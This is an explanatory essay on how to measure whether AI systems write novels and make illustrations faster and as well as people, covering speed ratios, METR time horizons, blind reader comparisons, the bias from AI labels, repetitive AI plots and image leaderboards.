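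The machine's time is just as uncertain. Midjourney's chief executive said an image takes perhaps 5, 10 or 50 quadrillion operations. Tomlinson and colleagues used the highest number, at which an image takes 40 seconds on one powerful chip and the machine is 288 times faster than the illustrator. At the lowest number, it would be 2,880 times faster. If an art director also spends half an hour writing prompts and choosing among the results, the machine is only about six times faster in either case. Tomlinson and colleagues also suspected that a person could draw a stick figure faster than an AI could.

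### From 1,333 times faster to 48

If a person takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to write a novel from first idea to final revision, a machine that produces a draft in 45 minutes is about 1,333 times as fast. This ratio greatly overstates the machine's speed advantage because it compares a finished book with a raw draft.

If a person spends 20 hours planning the book, reading the draft and revising it, the total is 20.75 hours and the ratio falls to about 48. In general, if the human novel takes H hours, the program runs for g hours and people put in p hours alongside it, then

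speed-up = H / (g + p)

| Comparison | Human side | AI side | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished novel against raw draft | 1,000 hours | 0.75 hours | 1,333 |
| First draft at Twain's pace against raw draft | 267 hours | 0.75 hours | 356 |
| Finished novel against a draft somebody reads once | 1,000 hours | 6.1 hours | 164 |
| Finished novel against a draft with 20 hours of human work | 1,000 hours | 20.75 hours | 48 |
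| Finished novel against a draft with 200 hours of human work | 1,000 hours | 200.75 hours | 5 |

The third row assumes that the book has 80,000 words and that the person reads 250 words a minute, so reading it takes over five hours. With 20 hours of human work, even an instant draft would raise the speed-up only from 48 to 50. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. A publisher in this position would gain more from a program whose drafts need ten hours of repair than from one that writes ten times faster.

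The 1,000-hour assumption is easy to dispute, and at 2,000 hours every ratio involving a finished novel doubles. Twenty hours may be too low for a good book. It is probably too high for Hart's experiment, because 200 novels at that rate would take 4,000 hours, or 77 hours every week of the year.

Writers save the most time by not reading AI-generated text before they publish it, but readers may notice. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* describes a romance in which a scene with a dragon prince is interrupted by a chatbot's note that it has rewritten the passage to be closer to another author's style. One careful reading before publication would probably have caught the note.

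### Fifty thousand meows

Programs would have counted as superhuman novelists long before they could write a decent page if speed were the only requirement. In 2013 Darius Kazemi tweeted an invitation to spend a month writing code that generates a 50,000-word novel, then share the novel and the code. This became National Novel Generation Month (NaNoGenMo), a play on an event in which people tried to draft 50,000 words of fiction during November.

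Kazemi let entrants define "novel" however they liked. Adweek quotes Kazemi as saying it could be the word "meow" 50,000 times. One entrant took a picture of the cover of *The Sun Also Rises* and looked up the nearest named colour for every pixel. The third contest attracted 188 projects.

An ordinary laptop can print 50,000 meows in less than a second. A person who writes the same number of words over the whole of November takes about 2.6 million seconds, so the meow program is millions of times faster in elapsed time. It easily beats the figure of 1,333 for the 45-minute romance, but nobody would finish the book it produces. Smithsonian Magazine's *Computers Write Novels Faster Than You Do* was right about the speed in 2014, and described reading a whole generated novel as a feat of endurance.

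Daly (2017), in *Why I love National Novel Generation Month*, explains that these books are often deliberately bad or unreadable, and calls them tributes to human creativity. It would therefore be unfair to treat them as failed attempts at literature, and they are poor evidence of how well programs could write at the time.

A speed threshold needs a quality bar, the minimum standard a work must meet before its speed counts. Otherwise a developer can always gain speed by skipping steps. AI Central describes a loop that would run faster without its self-criticism step, but reports that this step made the prose noticeably better. Some definitions combine speed with skill, such as forecasters' definition of a "superhuman coder".

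### Time horizons are not speeds

A time horizon sounds like a measure of speed, but it measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

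chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the AI's time horizon and b controls how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI's chance of success is one half. The formula does not include the time the AI takes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The best of them therefore finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the models themselves take, which might be twenty minutes or two days.

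According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. But a newer model can have a longer horizon and still be slower. Suppose an old model takes ten minutes to finish a programming task that takes a person two hours, and fails at anything much longer. Its successor checks its work more carefully and takes 30 minutes on the same task, but can also complete a 27-hour one. The short task now takes three times as long, even though the horizon has grown more than tenfold.

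Writing more books doesn't lengthen an AI's time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or programs could share the work. By the same rule, writing 200 novels at ten hours each counts as a ten-hour task done 200 times.

At the current rate, the horizon would reach a 1,000-hour novel in the middle of 2028, since going from 27 hours to 1,000 takes a little over five doublings, or about 19 months. That date is a poor guide to when a demanding editor would accept an AI-written novel, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on the tasks needing judgement that METR also tried in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations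 useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If a novel only has to be 80,000 readable words, AI can already write one.

Horizons, like speed ratios, depend on human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these timings as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

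Naam (2026) objects more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Writing a novel is more like messy work because it has no automatic test for success.

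Researchers can measure speed by holding the quality of the result fixed and counting the hours people need to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, chosen at random, and had eight hours of active working time to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

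The same design could work for novels. Organisers would give two groups of novelists the same brief and different models, then count the hands-on hours each group needed to reach the same quality. METR's participants could check their progress by running the code again, but the novelists would need new readers for every revised manuscript.

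## Judging whether AI fiction is good enough

A publisher who counts only the hours that go into acceptable novels still has to decide which novels are acceptable. A reader's opinion of a manuscript depends on their taste, what they compare it with and who they think wrote it.

Researchers can remove the last of these influences with a blind comparison, in which judges choose between works without knowing who or what made them.

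### How a blind comparison works

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a program's opening chapters are as good as those of its own authors. The program and the authors write from the same brief. An assistant removes anything that might reveal the source, then pairs each AI chapter with a human one. Each judge reads a pair and picks the better chapter. A coin toss decides which chapter comes first, in case judges tend to favour the one they read first. The AI's win rate is the share of comparisons it won, and a rate of 50% means the judges had no overall preference.

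Asking readers to pick a winner avoids the problem that people use marks out of five differently. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025), who ran a test on his blog with eight very short stories, thinks people who like books give lower marks to short stories. Such a habit would lower every score without changing which of two stories a reader prefers.

AI wrote four of the eight stories, and established fantasy authors, including Lawrence and Robin Hobb, wrote the other four. Each story was about 350 words long, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* identifies the model as ChatGPT 5. The AI stories scored higher on average, and the readers' favourite was an AI story. Lawrence reports that readers did no better than chance at guessing which stories were by AI. One of the authors also took the test, got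 four of five guesses wrong and ranked two AI stories highest.

Lawrence warned that the test was not rigorous, and several things could have distorted its results. The short length may have put the human writers at a disadvantage, because they are known for novels. Readers also dropped out. About 3,000 people voted on whether the first story was human, but only 1,129 were still voting by the end. The later scores would be too favorable to the AI if readers who disliked its stories were more likely to leave, and too unfavorable if readers who liked them were. Showing each reader the stories in a random order would have spread the losses evenly among them.

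Short texts can also favor the AI, because some faults, such as a plot that stops making sense in chapter twenty, appear only in longer works.

The choice of human texts matters just as much. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, a renowned Italian author. The result of such a test depends heavily on which Moravia story the organiser picks, since even great writers have weak ones. If the story is famous, readers may recognise it and will then know which text is human. A slip by the AI also reveals which text is whose. The chatbot's note in the dragon-prince romance, for example, would have made every judge suspect that book.

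### Trained writers and general readers

The imitation study by Chakrabarty and colleagues was much more careful. The researchers randomised the order of each pair and collected passages by three writers for every author, so no result depended on a single human text.

The 28 writers judged the passages, though never their own, and so did 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To judge quality, both groups picked the better-written passage of a pair. To judge style, they also saw a passage by the real author and picked the closer imitation. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which discourages random clicking.

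The researchers tested two kinds of AI. The prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same instructions as the writers. Each fine-tuned model was a copy of GPT-4o with extra training on one author's books. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. They kept the test passages out of the training and checked that the models were not copying sentences from the books.

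| AI | Judges | Question | Odds ratio | AI's share of choices | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted | General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
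| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | Style | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | Quality | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI, but its size is easy to misread. A ratio of 5.42 might suggest that general readers chose the AI more than five times as often as the human writer. In fact they chose it 70% of the time, a little over twice as often. The odds ratio here divides the odds that judges choose a passage if an AI wrote it by the odds that they choose it if a person did. When the AI wins a share p of the comparisons, its passages have odds of p/(1 − p) and the human passages have odds of (1 − p)/p, so

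odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Reversing this formula gives the shares in the table. For the fine-tuned models, they match the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

When the AI was only prompted, the writers judging the passages preferred the human one in about 73% of quality comparisons, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. This was partly because the writers disliked common features of AI prose, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, correctly flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and the more strongly it flagged a passage, the less the writers tended to like it. General readers did not rate such passages lower.

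Fine-tuning removed most of these habits. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, and both groups preferred them to the human ones. But the writers' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63% for the AI's share.

Kappa measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement. With two options and evenly split votes, judges would agree 50% of the time by chance. General readers' kappa of 0.08 for the quality of prompted passages therefore means that two of them picked the same passage only about 54% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to varied tastes. Some readers may also have been careless, but careless answers push the AI's share of votes towards 50%, so they would make a preference for AI look smaller and are unlikely to have created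 one.

The writers' kappa of 0.67 for the quality of fine-tuned passages means that two of them agreed about 84% of the time, yet the AI won only 58% of their votes. The AI's passage must therefore have been clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. A publisher who had someone to pick out the good passages would do much better than the average suggests.

The evidence on fine-tuning is limited. Its 4,320 judgements cover only 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model. The AI won most of its quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, but this figure mostly reflects the views of general readers, because 21 of them and only three writers judged each pair. The models were also trained on the same task used in the test, turning a description of events into a passage.

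Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which general readers also leaned toward AI writing. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. Quiz-takers are not a random sample, but the result is close to the 57% in the table.

### Six complete stories

A story with a good passage may not be good as a whole. In *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories. They had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT, and rate how good and how absorbing it was. They also told each reader that either a person or an AI had written the story. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, some of these labels were deliberately false so that the researchers could separate the effect of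 the text from the effect of the label.

Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026).

The experiment had 1,682 readers but only six stories, so a single weak story could have produced the result. If two of the human stories had scored the same as the AI stories and the third had scored 17% lower, the AI average would still have been 6% higher. That result would reflect one weak human story and wouldn't show anything about AI in general. Using sixty stories would help with this problem in a way that recruiting more readers would not.

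ChatGPT may not have invented its own plots. *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the newspaper 新京报, describes the AI stories as versions generated from the three human ones. If that is right, the experiment was a better test of ChatGPT's ability to write up someone else's plot than of its ability to invent one.

Sears and Weisberg then had about 900 other people read both kinds of story and guess who wrote them. Readers were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another. The researchers conclude that people could not tell the difference. If guessing would have scored 50%, though, 39% is noticeably worse, which suggests that readers noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says she thinks people assume that creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived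 experience. This might explain the result, because someone who assumes this and enjoys the AI story more will tend to credit it to the human.

Readers who said they knew AI well were better at guessing what had produced a passage, but those who said they knew fiction well were not. This does not necessarily conflict with the trained writers' dislike of prompted passages. Claiming to know fiction well is a much looser qualification than having a place on a leading writing programme, and disliking a passage is different from knowing what produced it.

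### What a label does

In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed humans had written. According to Il Foglio, a human label raised ratings by about 3%. If the label helped AI and human stories equally, correctly labelled AI stories would still have scored about 3% higher for quality than correctly labelled human stories, because readers preferred the AI text by more than they favoured the human label.

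Other researchers have also found this prejudice. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated stories lower if they were labeled as AI-written, even when a person had written them. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports the same effect for identical texts, and the university's *Lit bots beware* reports that it persisted when the researchers tried to reduce it.

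People may not act on this prejudice when they have to give up time or money to keep reading. Abel and Johnson had ChatGPT 4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave readers the first half, telling only some of them that an AI had written it. The researchers then measured how much of their participation pay readers would give up, or how long they would spend on a dull transcription task, to see the ending. Most gave the same time and money whatever the label, as the pair explain in BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?*, even though people say they prefer human stories. But someone halfway through a story may want to know how it ends whoever wrote it, whereas an AI label on a book in a shop can put a reader off before the first page.

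Publishers seem to take labels seriously. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals and shops have withdrawn books after accusations of AI use.

### Whose verdict counts

The right judges depend on who will read the book. A mass-market romance publisher sells to general readers, who preferred the AI's writing in the tests above. If their preferences are the standard, 2024 models with no special training could already write a short passage good enough to compete with a trained writer's.

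A literary imprint that depends on critics' respect should give more weight to judges like the 28 writers, who would have rejected most of the prompted passages and narrowly accepted the fine-tuned ones. A shop that labels its AI books needs judges who can see the labels, and should expect somewhat lower ratings than a blind test gives. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran only blind comparisons, so their results don't show whether judges would still prefer the fine-tuned prose if they knew AI had written it.

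None of these judges' verdicts supports the strict claim that AI writes better fiction than every human. The human work they judged consisted of writers' imitations of other people, very short pieces by fantasy novelists, and three short stories.

The publisher also has to decide how often the AI must win. A win rate of 50% against professional work is a natural standard for "as good as", but the standard for "good enough" could be lower. A publisher might happily sell a book that readers prefer to its typical title 40% of the time. By that standard, the prompted models pass with general readers but fail with the writers. At 25%, they pass with both, though only just with the writers. Two people who agree about every passage can therefore disagree about whether AI fiction is good enough, because they require different win rates.

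Win rates also favour books that nobody minds. Suppose one reader in ten adores a strange novel, while the other nine prefer a pleasant, forgettable one. The strange novel wins only 10% of comparisons, even though a tenth of the reading public could give a writer a very good living. AI models may have an advantage here. Cameron Jones, a psychologist quoted in Il Foglio, thinks they learn to resemble an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost everyone. Asano and Bastos found something similar in editing, where ChatGPT made prose polished and accessible at the expense of the stylistic expression that defines literary fiction. Organisers who care about devoted readers could, for example, ask judges whether they would buy the author's next book.

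### From passages to books

Blind tests of whole novels are expensive. At 250 words a minute, reading two 80,000-word novels takes nearly 11 hours. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid general readers about $15 an hour, so one comparison would cost about $160. Repeating their study's 2,160 quality judgements of prose by fine-tuned models and humans at this length would cost about $346,000. This may be one reason researchers who study longer fiction often use software to judge it.

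*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) tested complete stories of 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words, the length of a short novel). Its system, MAGNET, gives each character its own AI program that proposes the character's next action. A critic program sends back actions that are vague or out of character, and Claude Opus 4.7 turns the best of the remaining actions into prose. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as editors, listing faults and giving scores out of 100.

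The simplest method, in which Opus 4.7 wrote alone from a single prompt, lost the most points as stories got longer. Its score fell from 76.8 at 20 pages to 71.0 at 100, while MAGNET's fell from 82.6 to 79.6. At 100 pages, MAGNET was less than a point ahead of StoryBox, another system built from several AI programs. These averages come from only five stories at each length.

The MAGNET team found that characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, each of which adds a paragraph, and that the plot's goals became repetitive after about 40. They therefore made the system move the story into a new area of life every 40 steps, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. This keeps the plot moving, but a reader might notice that the major changes come at regular intervals, whereas a human novelist would normally change direction when it suited the story.

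Researchers disagree about whether software can judge fiction at all. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* that language models can't reliably tell good writing from bad. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of their AI editors' criticisms, without knowing which system had written each story, and agreed with 85% of Haiku's and 82.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's. This suggests that most of the faults the editors listed were real, but the check can't reveal faults they missed, so an editor could pass by flagging awkward sentences without noticing that the book is boring.

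Zierstek and colleagues work for Pageshift Entertainment, which trained its own model, much smaller than a leading chatbot, on about 6,000 public-domain books. The model learned to expand a request into a plan for the book, then into plans for chapters, and finally into the book's original text. The researchers compared the opening chapters it wrote for 360 requests with those written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used models to extract facts about each chapter and fixed rules to decide whether it passed seven tests drawn from narrative theory, rather than asking a model which chapter was better.

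One test was whether the chapter left an important mystery open. Pageshift's model passed 32.2% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each passed less than 8% of the time. The researchers suggest that chatbots learn to answer questions directly, which is unhelpful in fiction. Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests but lost to Opus 4.8 on three, including whether the opening situation was clear. Pageshift built the model, wrote the requests and chose the tests, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than these scores. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that readers would enjoy the chapter.

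Later chapters followed the plan less closely. The first chapter scored 73.1% for following its plan, and the last chapter tested scored 50.8%. Zierstek and colleagues call this insufficient for reliable book-length generation. A low score doesn't prove that a chapter is bad, since human novelists also abandon their outlines and sometimes write better books as a result. But it is a serious fault if the program leaves out a murder planned for chapter 12 and chapter 30 depends on it.

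| Test | Text that judges assessed | AI that wrote it | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Passages of up to 450 words | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Trained writers and general readers |
| Lawrence | Stories of about 350 words | ChatGPT 5 | Visitors to his blog |
| *Bot or not* | Short stories | ChatGPT | General readers |
| Abel and Johnson | Half a short story | ChatGPT 4 | General readers |
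| Ho and colleagues | Stories of up to 60,000 words | Systems including Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Zierstek and colleagues | First chapters | Pageshift's model, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Language models with fixed rules |

In these tests, people judged the short texts and software judged the long ones. The software compared AI systems only with each other, so its results can support the claim that one system writes better long stories than another, but not that either matches a human novelist. No panel of human readers judged the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and the 450-word results come from models that were two years old by late 2026. Newer models given a plain prompt would probably score higher with trained writers than the 27% recorded in 2024.

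A cheaper test with human readers would measure how far they get through a book. Organisers could give 200 people an AI novel and 200 similar people a published one in the same genre, both without an author's name, and record where each person stops reading. People who dislike a book would stop early, which would keep costs down. If as many people finish the AI novel as the published one, it has met a reasonable minimum standard for commercial fiction. Those who finish will also have read enough to notice if the plot falls apart halfway.

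### The same story again

Even a test with whole novels would miss similarities in plot that appear only when someone reads several. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested for this by asking which of two stories has a plot closer to that of a third. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on request, along with popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote stories from the same prompts.

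For most of the larger models, a story was closer to another story by the same model than to a person's story 80% to 90% of the time. If all the stories were equally varied, this would happen about half the time. A person's story was closer to another person's story than to a model's only 30.8% of the time. Software made most of these judgements. Human judges saw only 100 sets of three stories, but their answers followed the same pattern, and the software agreed with them in 82% of the cases that both assessed.

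A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal and Hatzel attribute this to models converging on an average story, and a simple geometric picture shows why that would produce the result. If each story is a point in a space with many dimensions, and human stories all lie at distance r from the centre in unrelated directions, then two human stories are about r√2, or 1.4r, apart. A model that always writes near the centre produces stories that are only about r from any human story.

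The obvious remedies did little to make the AI stories more varied. When Thennal and Hatzel showed the models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, the AI stories were still much more similar to each other than to human ones. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, also had little effect on models trained in the usual way on people's preferences.

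A 250-word story has little room for an unusual plot, so novels may be more varied. But a model's habits also have more time to show in a novel. AI Central described three detective novels whose author had to fix a second outline because it was too much like the first.

There is a good case for judging the quality of AI fiction without considering how much the works resemble one another. Someone who reads a single AI novel is no worse off because a thousand similar ones exist. Many readers also want similarity, which is why they buy the ninth book in a detective series. A standard that failed good books for resembling others would also fail much of romance fiction.

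The human figure of 30.8% also comes from comparing different people's work, while each model's figure comes from comparing its own outputs with one another. A single novelist repeats favourite themes too, so one novelist's figure might be much closer to a model's than the whole population's is. A fair test of whether a system matches one good novelist would compare how much the system repeats itself with how much that novelist does across several books.

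Anyone counting how many books a system can write should also consider originality. A claim that a program can produce 200 good novels a year means little if the novels are so similar that a reader who has finished three has effectively read them all. Originality also matters to the claim that AI could replace novelists in general, since readers would lose the variety that thousands of authors provide. A person can restore some of that variety by supplying the premises, as Pron's titles did for GPT-4's style, but the time spent doing so should then count as hands-on time.

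A publisher could test whether an AI system's novels still appeal to readers who have already read several by giving each reader five in a row and comparing each with a human novel in a blind test. If readers choose the AI's first book 55% of the time and its fifth only 35%, the books are good individually but not as a list. The five human novels should all be by one writer when testing a claim about a single author, and by five different writers when testing a claim about a publisher's whole list.

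## Judging whether an AI illustration is good enough

An illustrator has to match a text and satisfy a client. If a scene in a picture book has a girl in a yellow coat hiding from a fox in the snow, the picture has to show all of that and leave room for the words. The girl needs the same face and coat on the next page. If the publisher decides the fox is too frightening for four-year-olds, the illustrator has to soften it without changing the girl.

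Most blind comparisons of AI and human pictures test none of this. They show people finished pictures without a text or a brief and ask which ones they like or which ones a person made. The answers matter, since a picture that nobody likes won't help to sell a book, but a picture can win such a comparison and still be useless on the page it is meant to illustrate.

### Fifty pictures without labels

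The best-known comparison comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In autumn 2024, he posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. According to *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, about 11,000 people took part and the median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Alexander's choice of pictures made the test harder. He left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands. He also avoided human pictures with text or with tangled poses such as wrestling, because AI mostly couldn't draw these and readers would have known at once that a person had. That was fair in a test of whether people notice subtle differences in style. But a children's illustrator may have to draw two brothers wrestling under a shop sign, so the test left out some of the work that people were then clearly better at.

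The two pictures that readers most often named as their favourite were both by AI, as were six of the top ten. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed all the answers and found a much weaker preference. AI pictures made up 52% of the set and 55.6% of the favourites. Alexander had reported that even readers who loathed AI art preferred it, because their top two favourites were also by AI. But only 47% of all these readers' favourites were AI pictures, slightly below the 52% expected if they had chosen at random.

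People also tended to think a person had made the picture they liked best. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made only 55% of the time. Readers of AI short stories may also have assumed that good work must be made by a human.

Professional artists scored 66%, and five participants got 49 of the 50 pictures right. A friend of Alexander's who makes digital art as a hobby said one picture of a ruined gateway was recognisable as AI because its ornaments didn't look like anything, and disks that should have matched had different sizes and colours. The friend said human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. This kind of fault could matter more in a picture book than in an online quiz, because a child may study the same page every night for a month.

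### Liking and detecting

Researchers have since run more controlled comparisons. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with pictures in the same styles by DALL-E 2, an early image generator. Without mentioning AI, they asked 127 students which picture in each pair they liked more. They asked 137 others which one a computer had made.

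The first group preferred the AI pictures. The average student's share of AI choices was 0.48 standard deviations above 50%. If the shares followed a normal curve, about two students in three would have leaned towards the AI. The second group could pick out the AI pictures slightly better than chance. The pictures students liked most were also among the easiest to detect, so a picture doesn't have to pass as human to be popular.

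Each picture was only 200 pixels wide, about the size of a large thumbnail. A badly drawn hand that nobody notices at that size would be obvious in a double-page spread.

In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six paintings, each beside an AI counterpart from Stable Diffusion 3.5. People identified the AI picture 54.9% of the time. In two of the six pairs, most people mistook the human painting for the AI one, as 67.4% did in the worst case. Without that pair, the overall score would have been about 59%, so the result of a test with so few pictures depends heavily on which ones the organisers choose. Accuracy didn't simply rise with art training, since only the group with some art education did clearly better than chance.

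An AI label lowers people's opinion of a picture, as it does with fiction. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, isolated the effect by using only AI pictures. They generated 200 with Gemini 3 Pro Image and kept 94 that viewers couldn't reliably tell from human work. They showed 65 people some of these in pairs, labelling one picture in each pair as human-made and the other as AI-made, and swapped the labels for half the viewers. People liked the same picture less when it carried the AI label.

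The gap shrank when each picture came with about 30 words of interpretation. Picture books have words beside the pictures, so an AI label might do less harm there than in a gallery. But the words in the experiment explained the picture, whereas a story usually leaves the reader to connect the two.

### What a leaderboard ranks

Image leaderboards work much like the chatbot Arena, except that users compare pictures. They choose between two without knowing which model made which. On the Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

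The predicted result of a comparison depends only on the gap between the two models' ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,300 has meaning only within the group of models that were compared with each other. It doesn't show whether the top model is better or worse than human illustrators. To find out, organisers would have to include illustrators' pictures in the comparisons. This is awkward on a site where users expect a picture in seconds, but organisers could choose 100 briefs, commission the human pictures in advance and mix them in without labels.

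Developers also use such choices to train software that scores pictures automatically. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these programs, including PickScore, which was trained on the choices people made while generating pictures for themselves. The scores predict which picture people will prefer, but not whether they prefer it for its idea or its layout. Someone playing with a generator may choose the most spectacular dragon even if it leaves no space for the title an art director needs to add.

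### What "expert" would take

Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen as Expert by comparing them with the general public, not with illustrators. They call their ratings approximate and acknowledge that a firm rating would need a standard set of tasks, which they don't provide. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote that the ways researchers measure progress still lacked empirical grounding.

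The students' preference for DALL-E 2 over famous painters is better evidence than what Morris and colleagues gave, at least for single paintings in a familiar style. But none of those painters worked to the same brief as DALL-E 2, and most were making pictures to hang on a wall rather than to illustrate a page.

A proper test might give the system and 50 randomly chosen professional illustrators the same ten commissions, with the same rounds of changes. Art directors would then choose between the results without knowing who made them. If the system did better than 45 of the 50, its estimated rank would be the 90th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval from about the 78th to the 97th. To be 95% confident that it had reached the Expert level, it would have to beat at least 49 of them.

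DALL-E 2 would probably have failed such a test early because it drew hands and lettering badly. An art director can't print a picture of a hand with six fingers, even if the rest of it is beautiful.

### Following the brief

Image models have improved greatly at drawing what people ask for. In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet that within three years a model would get every element right in at least three of five complicated prompts. DALL-E 2 couldn't do it then. According to a summary of *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in January 2024, and ChatGPT 4o succeeded in June 2025. The target was sensible for a bet about progress, but a model could meet it and still produce two pictures out of five that a client would reject.

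A picture can include everything in the brief and still be a poor answer to it. *DesignTaste* tested this with 403 briefs reconstructed from award-winning designs. Each brief gave the subject and purpose but left the appearance open. One was for a magazine illustration about businesses that keep investing in their employees' well-being. Six image models each made one picture per brief, and a language model scored these and the award-winning works out of 100 without being told which was which.

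All six models scored below the winners on the 33 illustration briefs.

| Image model | Average difference from the award-winning illustrations |
|---|---|
| ArtArk | −0.7 points |
| GPT-Image-2 | −3.7 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | −4.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | −5.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −6.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | −11.0 |

These are strong results because the models were compared with award winners, a far higher standard than working illustrators. A publisher could easily be content with a picture four points below a prize-winner. Across all the briefs, which also covered posters, packaging and books, the models often matched or beat the winners on finish. Originality was the only quality on which every model scored below the winners.

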